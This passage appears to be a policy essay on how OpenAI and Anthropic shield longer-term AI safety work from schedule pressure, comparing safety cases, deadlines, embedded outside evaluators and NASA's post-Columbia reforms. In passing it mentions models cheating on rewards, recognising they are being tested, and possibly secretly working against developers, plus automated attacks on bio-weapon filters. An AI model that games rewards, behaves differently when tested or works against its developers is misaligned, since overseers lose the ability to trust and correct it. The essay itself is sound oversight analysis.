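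If all developers shared the same thresholds, none could use the excuse that its rivals are not bound by them. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers adopt the same limits and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that one reason the company gave was the competitive disadvantage caused by its own pause in September. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

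OpenAI would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that figures from different companies are hard to compare and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within the measured limit while its models became much more capable. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

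### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's current policy relies more on deadlines. The company publishes safety goals with target dates in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and reports whether it has met them. Anthropic calls the roadmap a "forcing function", because many of the goals need cooperation between departments that report to different people, and a public deadline gives those departments a reason to cooperate. The roadmap also sets deadlines for some longer-term work, which is usually postponed in favour of tasks that already have them.

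One goal was to build automated attacks on Anthropic's own safeguards that were better than any human testers could find. The company reported success in October, more than two months early. The automated system tried each of eight questions about biological weapons against each of three generations of the company's filters, and it matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations. It took a day or two, while the human testers had taken weeks to months.

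The security drive of spring 2026 also delayed two ambitious Anthropic research projects on security. This is the best-documented case of the drive displacing longer-term work. One project was to learn what the company's work would look like under extreme protection, including isolation from outside networks. The other was to check that a model's output really comes from a particular set of weights. The first phase was due on May 15, but on May 5 Anthropic moved the deadline to September 30. It said publicly that it wanted the staff to strengthen its existing defences, which it judged would do more for safety. On October 19 it reported that it had broadly achieved both parts of the first phase, though it had put off the matching physical protections in favour of other work.

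Alignment has fared worse. In October Anthropic retired its alignment goal while it considers which goals would be most useful. Part of that goal was to check samples of training data, and the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It was reasonable to stop a redundant check, although two reviews can miss the same fault. But the five dated goals that remain cover security, investigations of misuse, monitoring of the company's own AI development and two policy proposals. The monitoring should catch some bad behaviour by models, but none of the five goals sets a deadline for giving a more capable model good values. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, before the main security goal is due in July of that year.

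Anthropic says the roadmap may change, and that it will try not to lower its goals just because it couldn't carry them out. The only consequence of missing a date is some embarrassment for the company, so the roadmap helps only while outsiders read the updates.

### A safety authority outside the schedule

Deadlines do the most damage when the person who must meet them also decides whether a problem is serious. To separate these jobs, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended in 2003 that NASA create a technical authority to write the shuttle's engineering standards. Only this authority could grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a standard. It would also decide what counted as an abnormal event and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.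 Under this system, shuttle managers could not have classed falling foam as routine maintenance on their own.

NASA carried out part of this. It founded an engineering centre that could run its own tests. By early 2005 it had made its chief engineer the technical authority, and specialists held written warrants to decide on particular subjects. The following year, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, it replaced the warrants with a system run through the directors of its field centres. Engineers stayed outside the shuttle programme's chain of command and could appeal against the programme's decisions. But the last appeal went to the administrator, who answered to the president and Congress for the schedule.

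The arrangement was tested in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both opposed launching *Discovery* until engineers had redesigned more of the fuel tank's foam. Griffin overruled them. He argued that a delay would crowd the remaining flights together before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010, and that the crew could shelter at the space station if foam damaged their ship. Because the crew had that shelter, the two officials didn't appeal. The flight ended safely.

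The new system made the objection much harder to ignore, because people whose job was to raise it brought it to the top of the agency. Griffin still weighed the objection against the schedule, and the authority had no veto. The shuttle flew 22 missions after *Columbia* without losing a crew, but like the earlier runs of safe flights, this is weak evidence that the risk had fallen.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less power than the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA's safety body to have. The group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management can approve or reject its advice, and a committee of OpenAI's board oversees the decision. Management therefore settles any conflict between safety and the launch date unless OpenAI's board steps in.

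### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed using safety cases, which put the burden of proof on those who want to deploy a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Nuclear power and aviation have long used them. Before *Challenger*'s launch, the engineers had to prove that the cold was dangerous, and they couldn't. A safety case would have required the managers who wanted to launch to show that it was safe to do so in the cold, and missing tests would have counted against them.

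OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists what the documents should cover. Developers would remove rewards for cheating, track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and halt if the rate passes a limit. They would also keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release.

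*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes an approval process in which several senior managers would review the safety case for each training run. They would include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them could veto the run. Research leaders have the strongest reasons to let a run continue, so most of the protection depends on the head of safety. The managers responsible for a run would also be held accountable in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incidents. This would give them a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to avoid finding them.

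Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, so a junior employee wouldn't need the courage to interrupt an expensive run. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

By November 18, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI admits that this slows releases. It says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, so some could be made without the group seeing them. A team under pressure can also start with the conclusion and collect evidence to fit it.

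### Reassignment with a way back

People should sometimes leave longer-term work to help in an emergency. Temporary reassignment allows this while protecting their time for that work in the months afterwards. Before anyone moves, leaders list who is leaving, what work each person is putting aside and the conditions for their return. Leaders also set a date for checking progress, and someone not working on the emergency decides whether the conditions have been met.

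Whether people return to longer-term work depends largely on the condition set for their return. The exit criteria in Anthropic's security drive were tasks a team could finish. The FBI's order to leave no terrorism matter unaddressed had no end point, so it never required agents to go back to fraud cases. An organisation facing a lasting threat should therefore tie people's return to finished work or a fixed date, and hire permanent staff for whatever threat remains.

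It can also be too easy to declare that a condition has been met. OpenAI's September pause was to last until the company had more safeguards, and it ended after 11 days, according to IT之家. That may have been long enough, since the fault was a specific gap in an internet filter, but OpenAI was losing money while it judged whether it was confident enough to resume.

Anthropic's success is less encouraging for longer-term work than it looks, because the 150 engineers it borrowed came from product teams, whose managers wanted them back and could point to delayed features. Researchers borrowed from work on a future model most need a written condition for their return, because no customers are waiting for that work and few people will complain about their absence.

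### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators help counter normalization of deviance because they haven't spent years getting used to the organisation's faults. They agree with the company on what they can access, choose what to investigate within those limits, examine the evidence and publish their findings. The company usually keeps some power to remove secrets from the report.

Until recently, outside reviewers mostly depended on the company to know what to show them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on a copy of the report with five unpublished passages, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An outsider working this way can't easily ask about a problem that no one has mentioned. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable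 internal models but approved which private facts it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company is about to release anything. This suits longer-term risks because a dangerous model can do harm before anyone plans to sell it.

On October 15 Anthropic began carrying out its September pledge to let evaluators work inside the company. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, such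 as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need approval to publish.

OpenAI announced four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months to judge whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and intends to test its monitoring.
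- Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Critics think this falls well short of the "employee-level" access that Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo may speak to, and that its agreement with METR covers less than METR had proposed. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused, which makes the restriction less serious. In an NPR story republished by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor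 could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, takes a position between the two. He welcomes OpenAI's decision to admit credible assessors voluntarily, but concludes that it has not kept Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

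Anthropic has a similar difficulty. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group.

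Outsiders also lack time and people. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human's. These programmes are only weeks old, so it isn't clear whether an unfavourable report would change a company's decisions.

OpenAI's four assessments have a more basic gap. They cover models, tests and monitors, but not how many people and chips the company assigns to each danger or whether borrowed staff have returned. The Justice Department's Inspector General asked the FBI similar questions, and an evaluator with an employee's access could do the same at an AI company in a few days.

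Insurers might have a stronger motive to keep watching longer-term risks, because they pay when something goes wrong. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers can reduce harm best where ordinary market discipline is weakest, as with catastrophic accidents that hurt people who aren't customers. He thinks this won't happen by itself, and favours a narrow legal requirement that would lead developers to form one specialised insurer. Trout works for a company that insures AI. No insurer could pay for the very worst outcomes, but a premium that rose each time a company cut its longer-term safety work would make those cuts cost the company money that same year.

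### The case against binding rules

A rule that protects longer-term work commits people to the forecast they believed when they wrote the rule. When Anthropic looked into isolated computer networks, it became sceptical that they would be practical within the next year or two. If a rule had required it to build them, good engineers would have spent 2026 on a doubtful idea. Such a rule can also block a response that everyone agrees is right, like moving every security expert to stop a theft of model weights.

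The example of 100 safety staff gives a rough comparison of full flexibility with a rule that reserves 30% of staff for longer-term risks. When an emergency triples the weight on present threats for one quarter, managers with full flexibility increase the number of people working on those threats from 62.5 to 83. Under the rule, the number stops at 70. The table shows the gain over a year compared with moving nobody, depending on how late the borrowed staff return.

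| When people return | Full flexibility | 30% reserve |
|---|---|---|
| At once | +1.13 | +0.62 |
| One quarter late | +0.53 | +0.56 |
| Two quarters late | −0.06 | +0.49 |
| Not before the next emergency | −0.66 | +0.43 |

Flexibility is clearly better if the emergency is real and brief and everyone returns as soon as it ends. In that case, the reserve loses about 45% of the possible gain. A one-quarter delay in people's return cancels flexibility's advantage. Late returns do little harm under the reserve, because few people were allowed to leave.

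When an emergency comes every year, the gain or loss repeats each year. Flexibility is still better if people always return promptly. But the organisation has only three quarters to send them back before the next emergency, and if it doesn't, the longer-term team stays at 17 and every year's result matches the bottom row.

The case for a reserve is stronger when work has to be done in sequence. Suppose a three-year project makes no progress with fewer than 25 people. Under full flexibility, it stops for one quarter every year, even if everyone returns on time, and takes almost four years. With 30 people reserved, it never stops.

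The critics are right about extreme emergencies, and no fixed percentage suits both these and ordinary ones. If the weight on present threats rose tenfold instead of threefold, the best split would be 94 to 6, and the loss from keeping the reserve that quarter would be more than eleven times as large as in the ordinary emergency.

Supporters of rules can reply that a rule can let leaders change the number if they follow a set procedure. Leaders could draw on the reserve at any time, provided that someone with no responsibility for the schedule agreed within a few days, the exception lapsed after a month unless renewed, and they recorded which work had stopped. A yearly review would address outdated forecasts. Managers with full flexibility also rely on forecasts, but usually on unwritten ones that nobody can check. Anthropic followed much of this procedure when it moved its May deadline,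 although no outsider had to agree.

If leaders use an override every quarter and no disaster follows, they will come to see it as the normal way to staff an emergency, and the reserve will no longer protect longer-term work. The organisation can guard against this by tracking how often leaders invoke the override and how many days late people return to longer-term work. Both figures are available long before anyone knows whether that work was needed.
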